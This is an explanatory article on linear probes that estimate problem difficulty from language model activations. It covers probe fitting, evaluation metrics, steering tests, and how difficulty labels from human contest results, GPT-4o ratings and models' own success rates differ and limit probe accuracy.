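# Linear probes for problem difficulty in language model activations

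## What a difficulty probe is and how it is built

A difficulty probe is a small regression that estimates how hard a problem is from the numbers a language model computes while reading it. The model reads a problem, such as a question from a school mathematics competition, and the researcher stops it before it writes anything. By then the model has computed hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers. The probe tests whether those numbers encode the problem's difficulty simply enough for a weighted sum to recover it.

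Long reasoning takes a lot of compute. An estimate of difficulty made before the first word of an answer would let an operator reserve long reasoning for the problems that need it. Probes may also help explain why language models solve hard problems and then fail on ones that look easier, the puzzle that opens *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025). One possible explanation is that the models lack any internal measure of difficulty, which a probe can check.

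### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, about thirty of them in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each layer computes a correction to the vector at each token's position and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value after one layer, at one token position, is called an activation or hidden state, written h. In models of that size, h has three to four thousand entries. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token and uses these probabilities to pick the first token of its answer.

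The activation at a given token depends only on that token and the ones before it. An activation from the middle of a problem therefore reflects only the part of the problem up to that point, so a probe meant to cover the whole problem has to use an activation from the end.

Prompts to chat models have a fixed ending, which is convenient for probing. Developers train these models on conversations in a set format, the chat template, which surrounds the user's text with special markers. A few closing tokens follow the problem, ending the user's turn and starting the model's. In Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, these are a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that starts a new turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) shows this ending beside DeepSeek-R1's, which includes a marker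 that opens the model's reasoning, and the shorter ending of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model.

For a given model, the closing tokens are the same for every problem, so any difference in the activations at those tokens must come from what the model has carried forward from the problem text. *COSMIC* (2025), a paper on how models refuse harmful requests, gives two further reasons to use these activations: they reflect less of the prompt's particular content, and they come from the stage when the model prepares its first output token.

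Some studies use activations from other tokens or layers. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last token at the last layer. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over all the prompt's tokens, including those from before the model had processed the whole problem.

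### Fitting the weights

Building a probe starts with several hundred problems and a difficulty label for each. The labels may come from human test-takers, other models' scores or the probed model's own record, and the choice matters a good deal. Lugoloobi and Russell drew 500 problems from each of their datasets. They put each problem into the model's default chat template, ran the model over it once, and stored the activation at every layer for every closing token. With 28 layers and five closing tokens, each problem has 140 activations, and they fitted a separate probe for each combination of layer and token. Fitting changes only the probe's weights and leaves the model unchanged.

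The probe itself is one line of arithmetic. Lee and colleagues write it as

ŷ = w·h + b

where ŷ is the predicted difficulty, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The product w·h means: multiply each entry of the activation by its own weight and add up the results. Fitting means finding the weights that make the squared gap between prediction and label, averaged over the training problems, as small as possible.

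A probe with some 4,000 weights fitted to 500 problems has far more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of weights reproduce all 500 labels exactly. The same would be true if the labels were shuffled at random, so the researcher learns nothing from a perfect fit to the training problems. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, warned that a probe with too many features can overfit, which makes its measurements meaningless.

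The usual remedy is to charge the probe for large weights. Lugoloobi and colleagues drop the constant b and minimise a squared error with such a charge added:

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here i runs over the training problems, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. Statisticians call this ridge regression. Suppose an activation has only two entries, both equal to 1, and the label is 2. The weights (1, 1) give the right answer, and so do (100, −98). Their sums of squares are 2 and 19,604, so the penalty rules out the second pair, and with a small λ the fitted weights are almost exactly (1, 1). Smaller weights keep small changes in the activations from causing large errors in the prediction. If the first entry is 1.1 instead of 1 on the next problem, the weights (1, 1) predict 2.1, while (100, −98) predict 12.

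Somebody still has to pick λ, the layer and the position. Lugoloobi and colleagues try eight values of λ, from 0.001 up to 10,000 in steps of ten, at every layer and every closing token. On 140 places that comes to 1,120 fitted probes, and the best of 1,120 will look good partly by luck. They therefore fit on one set of problems, choose on a second, and score the winner once on a third that played no part in either step. For problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the three sets hold 640, 160 and 2,975 problems. (Their appendix describes this fixed hold-out; their main text speaks of five-fold cross-validation.)

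Lugoloobi and Russell use five-fold cross-validation. They split the 500 problems into five groups of 100, fit the probe on four groups, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set. The final score is the average of the five rounds. They use this same average both to choose the best layer and position and to report the result, so chance slightly inflates the reported score.

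Luck of this kind can account for most of a result when the signal is weak. Ishraq and colleagues analysed a baseline probe from a 2026 competition that predicted whether a model that had solved a problem would still answer correctly after the problem was changed. The organisers reported an accuracy of 58.4%. Averaged over layers, the probe's accuracy was 50.1%, about chance. It was 55.2% when Ishraq and colleagues chose the layer using different data from the data used to score the probe.

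### Logistic probes, small networks and differences in means

Often the label records only whether the model solved the problem. Researchers then use logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum z = w·h + b into a probability through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88, and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. Fitting minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the actual outcome. This penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the probe predicts success with probability 0.88, the loss is 0.13 if the model succeeds and 2.13 if it fails.

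*Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) fits a probe of this form to separate hard problems from easy ones, but uses a selected set of neurons as input instead of the whole activation. Lugoloobi and colleagues add the same penalty on large weights as before. They also use the validation problems to rescale the probe's outputs (Platt scaling), so that problems with a prediction of 0.7 are solved closer to 70% of the time.

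Probes can be nonlinear. Lugoloobi and colleagues also fit a small neural network, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), with 256 intermediate units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and passes it on only if it is positive. The output is a weighted sum of what the units pass on. An MLP can capture nonlinear relationships, for example if problems were hard at both extremes of a direction and easy in the middle. But for an activation with 4,000 entries it has about a million weights, which makes it easier to memorise the training problems.

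*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised in 2019. They gave the training examples random labels and refitted the probe. Success on random labels can only come from memorisation, so the gap between the probe's scores on real and random labels, which they called selectivity, measures how much its performance depends on information in the activations. Linear probes tended to have a larger gap than non-linear ones, which is one reason to prefer them. Belinkov adds that the check suits properties of single words and that there is no clear way to extend it to whole sentences. Difficulty is a property of a whole problem, so the check does not directly apply to difficulty probes.

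Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, give a different reason for using a linear probe. They cared more about how the information is represented than about getting the highest score. The information is a simple feature of the activations if one linear direction separates the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong, and it is stored in a more complex way if only a neural network can find it.

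Their probe does without fitting altogether. They average the activations over the questions that the model answered correctly, average them again over the questions it got wrong, and subtract one average from the other. The result, a difference in means, is a vector w pointing from failure to success. To score a new question they take its activation h, subtract the midpoint μ between the two averages, and measure how far the remainder extends along w:

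score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

The method needs few examples. On trivia questions, 160 were enough to find a robust direction, and 2,560 matched the result from the full set of 48,540. Reversing the subtraction, to hard minus easy, makes the vector point towards difficulty.

Ridge weights, logistic weights and differences in means all have as many entries as the activation, so each is a direction in activation space. Any of them can serve as a difficulty direction, with the probe predicting greater difficulty for activations that lie further along it. These directions can differ even on the same data because the regressions, unlike the difference in means, correct for correlations between the activation's entries.

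### Spearman correlation and AUROC

For labels on a scale, most studies score a probe by Spearman correlation, ρ, which compares two rankings. Take five problems whose true order from easiest to hardest is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a probe that ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Two problems are each one place off. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference in rank for each problem and n the number of problems. Here Σd² is 2 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the probe had swapped the easiest problem with the hardest and left the rest alone, Σd² would be 32 and ρ would fall to −0.6. One swap costs little or a lot depending on how far apart the two problems are.

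Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* that rankings suit this subject because a rank correlation is unaffected by shifts of scale and handles fine-grained ratings and coarse grades such as easy, medium and hard in the same way. However, it measures only order, so a probe that predicts 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55 for five problems whose true difficulties rise from 0 to 1 gets a perfect score of 1.

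For yes-or-no labels, the usual metric is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three problems the model solves, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it fails. The probe correctly orders five of the six pairs of a success and a failure, missing only 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

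The AUROC needs no cut-off between predicted success and predicted failure, and it is not inflated when the model solves most of the problems or fails most of them. The second property matters more as models improve. GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, with a majority vote over five attempts, solves 92% of the test problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics. A probe that always predicted success would be 92% accurate on those problems, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

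The score is unreliable, though, when the model fails few problems. For this same model, the probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted to problems from the harder AIME competition scored 0.761 on the validation set and 0.286 on the test set. That test set has 30 problems and the model fails very few of them, so misranking one or two failures can push the score below chance. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the validation and test scores were 0.850 and 0.860.

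### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A good score on unseen problems shows that information about difficulty is linearly available in the activations, meaning that a weighted sum recovers it. In a sense the information was already in the text of the problem, since that is the model's only input. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion and the raw code of the image file. The code holds at least as much information as the picture, but a person would need the picture to recognize the lion in time to escape. Similarly, the layers of a network add no information about the input but rearrange it into forms that later steps can use easily, and a probe measures how far this rearrangement has gone.

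Even an untrained network can make information easier for a linear probe to read. When Alain and Bengio put probes into a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe's score therefore needs a baseline. Researchers studying problem difficulty usually compare it with predictions made from a problem's length or wording alone.

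A probe's score cannot show that the model uses the information, which Belinkov counts as a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's success is a correlation between activations and labels. Belinkov cites his own work with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy, in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the model had learned. Similarly, a probe might recover a problem's difficulty from activations even if nothing later in the model depends on that information.

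Tests of whether models use the grammatical information that probes read have had mixed results. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to read whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, then adjusted the model's activations to move the probe's reading towards the correct answer. The model got better at matching verbs to subjects, so it was using what the probe read. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues deleted information, such as parts of speech, by repeatedly fitting linear probes and removing the directions they found. The model's word predictions did not always get much worse, even where the probe had scored high. The two studies looked at different properties and different models, and they don't establish a general rule, so each new property has to be tested separately.

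In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in setting three conditions for saying that a model represents a feature. The activations must carry information about the feature, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the model to get the feature wrong. A probe score is evidence only about the first condition.

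The standard test of whether a model uses difficulty information is steering. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the difficulty direction to its activations, replacing h with h + αw, and observes its behaviour. The number α is the steering strength, and a positive α pushes towards "harder". If the model uses the information, a push towards harder ought to change its behaviour, for instance by making it reason for longer. Lugoloobi and Russell use the weights of a fitted probe as w and vary α from −3 to +3. Lee and colleagues instead strengthen or weaken attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. A push that leaves behaviour unchanged is harder to interpret than one that changes it. Ishraq and colleagues fitted probes that predict from the prompt how long a model will reason, and these did well on held-out problems (ρ between 0.77 and 0.79).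 But when they pushed one model along the direction at one layer, the probe's reading at later layers changed and the reasoning length did not. Either the model doesn't use that direction, or the push was too weak or in the wrong place. They tried only one strength, and their probe draws on twenty to fifty directions at once.

### Earlier work, and what models say when asked

Belinkov traces probing back to 2015, when Arne Köhn, and separately Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from the fixed vectors that older systems assigned to words. A year later, Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier at every layer of image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers, which measure temperature in many places without changing it.

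Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) moved from grammar to a model's own abilities in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to predict, before the model proposed any answer, the probability that it would answer a question correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each question, they drew 30 answers from the model and used the share of correct ones as the target. They added an output to the model and read it at the last token of the question. On unseen trivia questions, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.86.

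This differs from a probe in that Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the new output. The result therefore shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, but not how much of that information was already in its activations before retraining.

They also raised a doubt, in a footnote, that applies to every difficulty probe since. The predictor might have learned only how hard a question is in general, not whether this particular model knows the answer. To test this, they compared two models, A and B, that had the same design but different training data, using the questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A could answer and 0.408 on those only B could answer. Model B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each predictor had learned something specific to its model, but the difference was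 small, at about six percentage points.

Asking a model to rate a problem's difficulty works poorly, even when its activations contain that information. Li and colleagues gave more than 20 models, up to GPT-5, exam questions with their correct answers and had them rate the difficulty. The ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.28 with difficulty measured from real students' performance, against 0.8 and more for the best probes on competition mathematics. The average was 0.41 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission test, and 0.13 on medical licensing questions. Bigger and newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 reached 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44. The ratings were also almost useless for predicting the models' own mistakes, with AUROC scores close to 0.5.

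The confidence a model states in words is little better as a predictor. Kadavath and colleagues tried training their models to state a percentage, but saw no major gain in early experiments and kept using the numerical output. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their difference-in-means direction, fitted on trivia, with the confidence that models stated when prompted. The direction predicted success better on other factual questions, but neither method was useful for predicting success on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

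These comparisons somewhat overstate the probes' advantage. Li and colleagues used different questions and mostly different models from the probing studies, so 0.28 and 0.8 are not directly comparable. A difficulty probe is also trained on several hundred labelled problems, while a model answering a prompt gets none. Some of the gap between probes and prompted answers must come from that training, and none of these studies measures how much.

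## Human ratings, other models' scores and a model's own failures as measures of difficulty

Difficulty labels from people, other models and the probed model's own attempts often differ on which problems are hard. They also contain different amounts of random error, which can make one kind of difficulty look easier to read from activations than another.

### Item response theory and the Rasch formula

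The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of people who get a problem wrong. This works as long as everyone attempts the same problems. But if half the entrants solve a problem in a contest for 13-year-olds, and half solve another in a contest for the country's best school-leavers, the two problems are not equally hard. Item response theory (IRT), a standard tool in educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the solvers and the difficulty of the problems together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each solver an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, and sets

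P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where σ is the same function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), that a logistic probe uses. A solver whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has an even chance. Take two solvers, Anna with ability 1 and Ben with ability −1, and two problems with difficulties 0 and 2:

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (ability 1) | σ(1) = 0.73 | σ(−1) = 0.27 |
| Ben (ability −1) | σ(−1) = 0.27 | σ(−3) = 0.05 |

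Researchers start with a table of right and wrong answers and look for the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most likely. If Anna could try two problems 100 times each and got 73 right on one and 27 on the other, the natural logarithms of her odds would be about 1 and −1, so the problems' difficulties would differ by about 2.

In the table, moving from the first problem to the second divides both Anna's and Ben's odds of success by 7.4. The Rasch model allows solvers to differ only in their overall level of success, so the same problems are hard for everyone. If Ben is good at the second problem and bad at the first, the model treats his answers as chance.

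### Student results and contest ratings

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, assembled six datasets with a numerical difficulty for every problem. Several probing studies use the mathematics part, E2H-AMC. It holds 3,975 problems from the AMC, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The organisers of the first two publish the percentage of entrants who solved each problem, and Ding and colleagues calculated the same figure for the HMMT from its score sheets. To these percentages they fitted a Rasch model with an extra term for guessing:

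P(correct) = c + (1 − c) σ(θ − b)

Here c is the chance of guessing the right option at random. With five options, c would be 0.2, and Ben's chance on the harder problem would rise from 0.05 to 0.24. They then rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. A problem about two people frosting cupcakes gets 0.13, and one about the integers in a 16 × 16 table, from the HMMT February round, gets 0.78.

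These labels rest on real results, but a low percentage of correct answers could mean either that the problem was hard or that the entrants were weak. Ding and colleagues therefore assume that entrants to a given contest are equally able from year to year. To put different contests on one scale, they use contest ratings from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an online community for competition mathematics, so each label partly reflects expert opinion about the contest the problem came from. They also removed the answer options from the AMC problems, so a language model has to answer without the list that students could choose from. The guessing term accounts for lucky guesses, but not for students using the options to check their work.

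For competitive programming, Ding and colleagues used 7,663 problems from the contest site Codeforces. Contestants there improve over time, so instead of assigning each a fixed ability, the researchers used Glicko-2, a refinement of the Elo system for rating chess players. They treated each submission as a game between the contestant and the problem. The expected result of a game again follows the Rasch formula, with the two ratings in place of ability and difficulty, and a factor that shrinks the gap between them when a rating is uncertain.

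### Levels that people or models assign

MATH sorts its problems into five coarse difficulty levels. Human labels like these are costly to collect at scale, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) adds that they mainly reflect how hard a problem seems to people, which may differ from how hard it is for current models.

Experts' difficulty ratings can correlate strongly with human performance. In *How Hard is Math?*, Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) collected 360 problems from the Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates, along with the competitors' scores. The problems had AoPS ratings of 7, 8 or 9, and even over that narrow range, the ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with the scores.

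DeepMath, another common source of labels, takes its difficulty levels from GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the dataset in *DeepMath-103K*, had GPT-4o rate each problem six times using the AoPS guidelines and averaged the ratings. They report that most of the problems come from discussions on the forum Math StackExchange. Lee and colleagues, who trained their probe on the DeepMath levels, describe the dataset differently, as carefully annotated and drawn from mathematical Olympiads.

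They took this method from *Omni-MATH* (2024), a collection of Olympiad problems. Its problems received AoPS scores directly if AoPS had rated their contest, and GPT-4o rated only the rest. A forum question belongs to no contest, so its DeepMath level comes entirely from a language model. Li and colleagues found that such ratings agree only weakly with students' results. A probe that predicts DeepMath levels well therefore reproduces GPT-4o's ratings, which is weaker evidence about human difficulty than the same success on AMC problems. The 95,000 main problems have levels of 5 and above, and He and colleagues added 8,000 easier ones from another dataset, so a probe might also partly be telling the two collections apart.

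### Scores pooled over many models

No public record exists of how people did on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Ding and colleagues instead fitted an IRT model to the answers of thousands of language models on the public Open LLM Leaderboard, treating the language models as the students. Their main text presents the labels as the collective result of those thousands of models. In an appendix, they report that they searched for a subset of models whose average accuracy ranked the problems as closely as possible to the way people ranked them, so the labels are model scores selected to resemble human opinion. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in the same way.

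This weakens Ding and colleagues' check. They showed 50 students pairs of problems and asked which was harder, with five students judging each pair. The majority agreed with the GSM8K labels on 94% of the pairs. Agreement was 74% for a school science dataset and 73% for a common sense dataset, both labelled in the same way. But the pairs were easy to order, because Ding and colleagues chose problems whose leaderboard accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points and left out pairs whose estimated difficulties were too close. And if the search for a subset used these same judgements, the search itself produced some of the agreement.

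Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) use a pooled scale without this human adjustment in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They took 500 problems each from Codeforces, MATH and a set of logic puzzles, had 32 language models attempt them repeatedly, and fitted a separate Rasch model to each set. The language models' abilities can be read the same way as Anna's and Ben's. On the programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an ability of −3.28, and a model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning has −0.99. The gap of 2.29 means that the second model's odds of solving any given programming problem are about ten times the first's.

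The scale remained stable when Gjølbye and colleagues removed one model at a time and refitted it. Each new ranking of problems had a Spearman correlation above 0.99 with the original. However, no model ever solved 43 of the programming problems or 30 of the mathematics problems, so the models' answers can't be used to rank these hardest problems against each other.

### The probed model's own failures

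A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore define a problem's difficulty for a particular model by the model's success rate, the chance that one attempt is correct. They estimate this rate as the share of correct answers in K attempts, with K = 50 for the small Qwen models and K = 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, which takes more compute to run.

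They also use yes-or-no labels, which depend on how the final answer is chosen:

- Greedy: the model always takes the most probable next token and so produces a single fixed answer, which is right or wrong.
- Maj@K: the most frequent answer among K attempts has to be correct.
- Pass@K: at least one of the K attempts has to be correct.

Suppose five attempts at a problem give 12, 12, 7, 9 and 12, and the correct answer is 7. The estimated success rate is 0.2, and the problem counts as a failure under Maj@5 but a success under Pass@5. A model with a success rate of 0.2 has a 67% chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts, since 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. If its wrong answers are all the same, it has only a 6% chance of a correct majority vote. With a success rate of 0.6, these chances rise to 99% and 68%.

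How difficult a problem is for a model also depends on how long the model is allowed to reason. By majority vote over five attempts, GPT-OSS-20B solves 60% of the AMC problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 84% at its highest. So at least 23% of the problems go from failed to solved with no change in the model's weights.

The phrase "model-derived difficulty" can mean a label based on the probed model's own failures or one pooled from many models' results. Lugoloobi and Russell call the GSM8K labels "LLM-derived" and contrast them with human ones, but the probed model's own failures barely affect those labels. The refits by Gjølbye and colleagues show that one model's answers have little effect in a large pool. If 31 models solve a problem and the probed model fails it every time, the pooled label will still be "easy". A weak probe score on GSM8K labels is therefore evidence that activations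 poorly reflect other models' results, but it doesn't show whether they reflect the probed model's own chance of success.

### How far the labels agree

Pooled-model difficulty agrees moderately with the conventional labels. Difficulty on the scale of Gjølbye and colleagues has a Spearman correlation of 0.55 with Codeforces ratings, 0.42 with MATH levels, and 0.56 with the number of clauses in the logic puzzles. Each clause is a condition, and the solver must decide whether all of them can hold at once. The number of clauses is a feature of the puzzle, so this label doesn't involve human solvers.

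Gjølbye and colleagues expected only moderate agreement, partly because MATH levels are so coarse, but coarseness cannot explain much of the gap. If the five levels held equal numbers of problems and divided the models' difficulty ranking into five consecutive blocks, the correlation would still be about 0.98. Random error in the pooled scale is also an unlikely explanation, because the scale changes little from one refit to the next. Most of the gap must come from real differences between how difficult problems are for the models and the difficulty their levels represent, or from errors in the levels.

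Among very hard problems, human difficulty ratings can be almost unrelated to models' accuracy. Human scores on the Putnam problems followed the expert levels closely, but the six models that Helzerman and colleagues tested, mostly small ones, were about equally accurate at levels 7, 8 and 9. Across wider ranges of difficulty, ratings and accuracy are related. *RIDE* (2025), a study of how models perform on altered mathematics problems, found a correlation of −0.52 between AoPS-style levels and models' average accuracy.

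Kordi and colleagues report weaker agreement still. They fitted Rasch models to leaderboard results on six datasets, with more than 4,000 models for each, and compared the resulting difficulty estimates with what they call human-based measures. Most correlations were close to zero. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. The number of steps in MATH had a correlation of −0.08. But answer length and step counts only roughly indicate how hard a problem is for people, and none of the measures is based on how people performed. The low correlations may therefore reflect poor measures as much as a difference between people and models.

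*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the probability that a model gives to the correct option with the share of real test-takers who chose it, using school tests that include the US national assessment (NAEP). For individual models, the correlations on the NAEP were low and few were statistically significant, although the sets of questions were small. Larger models showed no clear advantage.

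### How random error in a label limits a probe

A success rate estimated from a few attempts is partly luck, and no probe can predict luck. Let p be the model's true success rate on a problem, the share it would get right over endless attempts. With K attempts the researcher observes p̂, which equals p plus an error. If the attempts are independent, the error averages zero and has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. Across a set of problems, the two sources of variation add up:

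Var(p̂) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K

where E stands for the average over problems. The part of the observed variation that comes from real differences between problems is called the reliability:

reliability = Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K)

Now imagine a perfect probe that outputs p exactly. Its covariance with the observed rates is Var(p), because the errors are unrelated to p. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a Pearson correlation (the ordinary correlation between values, where Spearman's uses ranks) of

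Var(p) / √(Var(p) · Var(p̂)) = √reliability

Nothing in the prompt reveals which way the luck will fall, so no predictor based on the prompt can be expected to do better.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then Var(p) is 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. With 50 attempts per problem, the reliability is 0.96 and the ceiling is 0.98. With five attempts, they are 0.71 and 0.85.

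If the model is instead right 90% of the time on average, and its success rates follow a Beta(9,1) distribution, half of the problems have rates above 0.93. The rates vary much less, with Var(p) at 0.0082, while the average of p(1 − p) is 0.082. With five attempts per problem, the reliability is one third and the ceiling is 0.58. The model would solve about 64% of the problems on all five attempts, so the labels could not rank those problems against each other. Fifty attempts would raise the ceiling to 0.91.

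The ceiling depends on how success rates are distributed across problems, so a high average doesn't always mean a low ceiling. A model that always solves nine problems in ten and never solves the tenth is also right 90% of the time, but its results don't vary between attempts, so the ceiling is 1. Researchers can estimate the distribution from the repeated attempts. Strictly, the formula applies only to Pearson correlation. Random error also lowers Spearman correlation, though not by exactly the same amount. Greedy labels don't have this source of error, because a greedy answer is the same every time.

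This matters for Lugoloobi and colleagues, who use five attempts for GPT-OSS-20B and compare reasoning settings at which its accuracy differs widely. If the model's success rates cluster near 1 at the highest setting, a probe's correlation with them will fall even if the activations are as informative as at lower settings.

Human labels have far less of this error. If half of 10,000 students solve a problem, the standard error of that share is 0.005, compared with 0.22 for a model that solves a problem half the time and is given five attempts. The pooled GSM8K labels may also be noisy. Ding and colleagues report uncertainties for a few example problems. On the scale from 0 to 1, these are 0.11 and 0.30 for two GSM8K problems, and 0.02 to 0.09 for four problems from the mathematics competitions. When a probe scores higher on AMC difficulty than on GSM8K difficulty or the model's own success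 rate, less noisy labels could account for part of the difference.

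## How accurately human-rated difficulty can be read, and where in the network

Linear probes can rank competition problems by human difficulty quite accurately, even in small models. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted probes to 60 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The best probes reached a Spearman correlation of 0.88 on AMC problems, 0.81 on Codeforces problems, and 0.58 on the pooled labels for GSM8K.

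If the probe's predictions and the labels roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a probe with a correlation of 0.88 will correctly pick the harder of two randomly chosen problems about 85% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.81 about 81% of the time.

Many of those pairs are easy to rank, though, because the AMC set runs from the AMC 8, a contest for children of about 13, up to the Harvard-MIT tournament. This wide spread of difficulty raises the correlation. If a probe's prediction equals the true difficulty plus a random error of fixed size, a correlation of 0.88 on this set would fall to about 0.68 on problems with half the spread in difficulty. (The calculation is for Pearson correlation, but Spearman behaves similarly.) The 0.88 therefore depends partly on the mix of contests.

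### Model size

Model size makes little difference on the AMC problems. The twelve models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and no model scored above 0.884. On Codeforces the scores vary much more, from 0.52 to 0.81. The table gives some of the results for chat models. Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models.

| Chat model | AMC | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.826 | 0.677 |
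| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.851 | 0.612 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.847 | 0.629 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.864 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.850 | 0.720 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.880 | 0.698 |

A probe can rank problems by difficulty even if the model can't solve them. Qwen2.5-1.5B solves about 7% of AIME problems by majority vote, but on the AMC set, which includes AIME problems, its probe does as well as the one for the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family.

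Lugoloobi and Russell summarise the effect of size with a power law. It describes the gap between a probe's score and a perfect score of 1:

1 − ρ = C · N^(−γ)

Here N is the number of parameters, C is a constant, and γ determines how fast the gap shrinks as models grow. The fitted γ is small for both AMC (0.045) and Codeforces (0.066). Increasing N tenfold multiplies the AMC gap by 10^(−0.045), or 0.90, so a score of 0.84 would rise to about 0.86. The same increase shrinks the Codeforces gap by 14%. Halving the AMC gap would take about five million times as many parameters.

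The fit is also modest. On AMC, where Lugoloobi and Russell call the relationship strong, size accounts for only 40% of the variation between models in the logarithm of the gap (R² = 0.40). Other differences between models account for the rest. For example, Llama-3.1-8B beats the larger Qwen2.5-32B on both datasets.

The formula also assumes that a large enough model would reach a score of 1, but errors in the labels make that impossible. The difficulties in the AMC set have a standard deviation of 0.24. If the uncertainties that Ding and colleagues give for four of its problems, 0.02 to 0.09, are typical, a probe that predicted every problem's true difficulty exactly would score about 0.97. The best probes would then be less than 0.1 below the maximum, so larger models could improve the score only a little.

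### Chat training and specialised fine-tuning

Chat training affects probe scores more than model size does on Codeforces, but has almost no effect on AMC. In 23 pairs of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and its chat version, the chat version scores higher on Codeforces in 22, by 0.08 to 0.09 on average. For Llama-3.1-70B, the score rises from 0.649 to 0.811. On AMC, the average difference is 0.003.

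The prompts may explain the contrast, though nobody has tested this. Codeforces problems average about 500 tokens, compared with 100 for AMC problems, and several formatting instructions follow each Codeforces problem in the prompt. The model has to carry information about difficulty past those instructions to the closing tokens, and chat training may increase how much it carries.

Further specialisation had mixed effects on Codeforces. Lugoloobi and Russell compared specialised models with the general Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size. Three of the specialised models scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher at 7 billion parameters, but three scored 0.05 to 0.06 lower at 32 billion. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that specialisation helps small models refine their representation of difficulty but may disrupt it in large ones.

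The evidence for this is weak. The three 32-billion-parameter models that scored lower are Qwen2.5-Coder, a version for programming, and two of its variants, OpenHands and SWE-agent, which developers trained for software engineering tasks. The variants scored 0.669 and 0.657, and Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.656, so the training that produced Qwen2.5-Coder may explain all three drops. With 500 problems, the random error in a Codeforces score is also nearly 0.03, about half the size of these drops.

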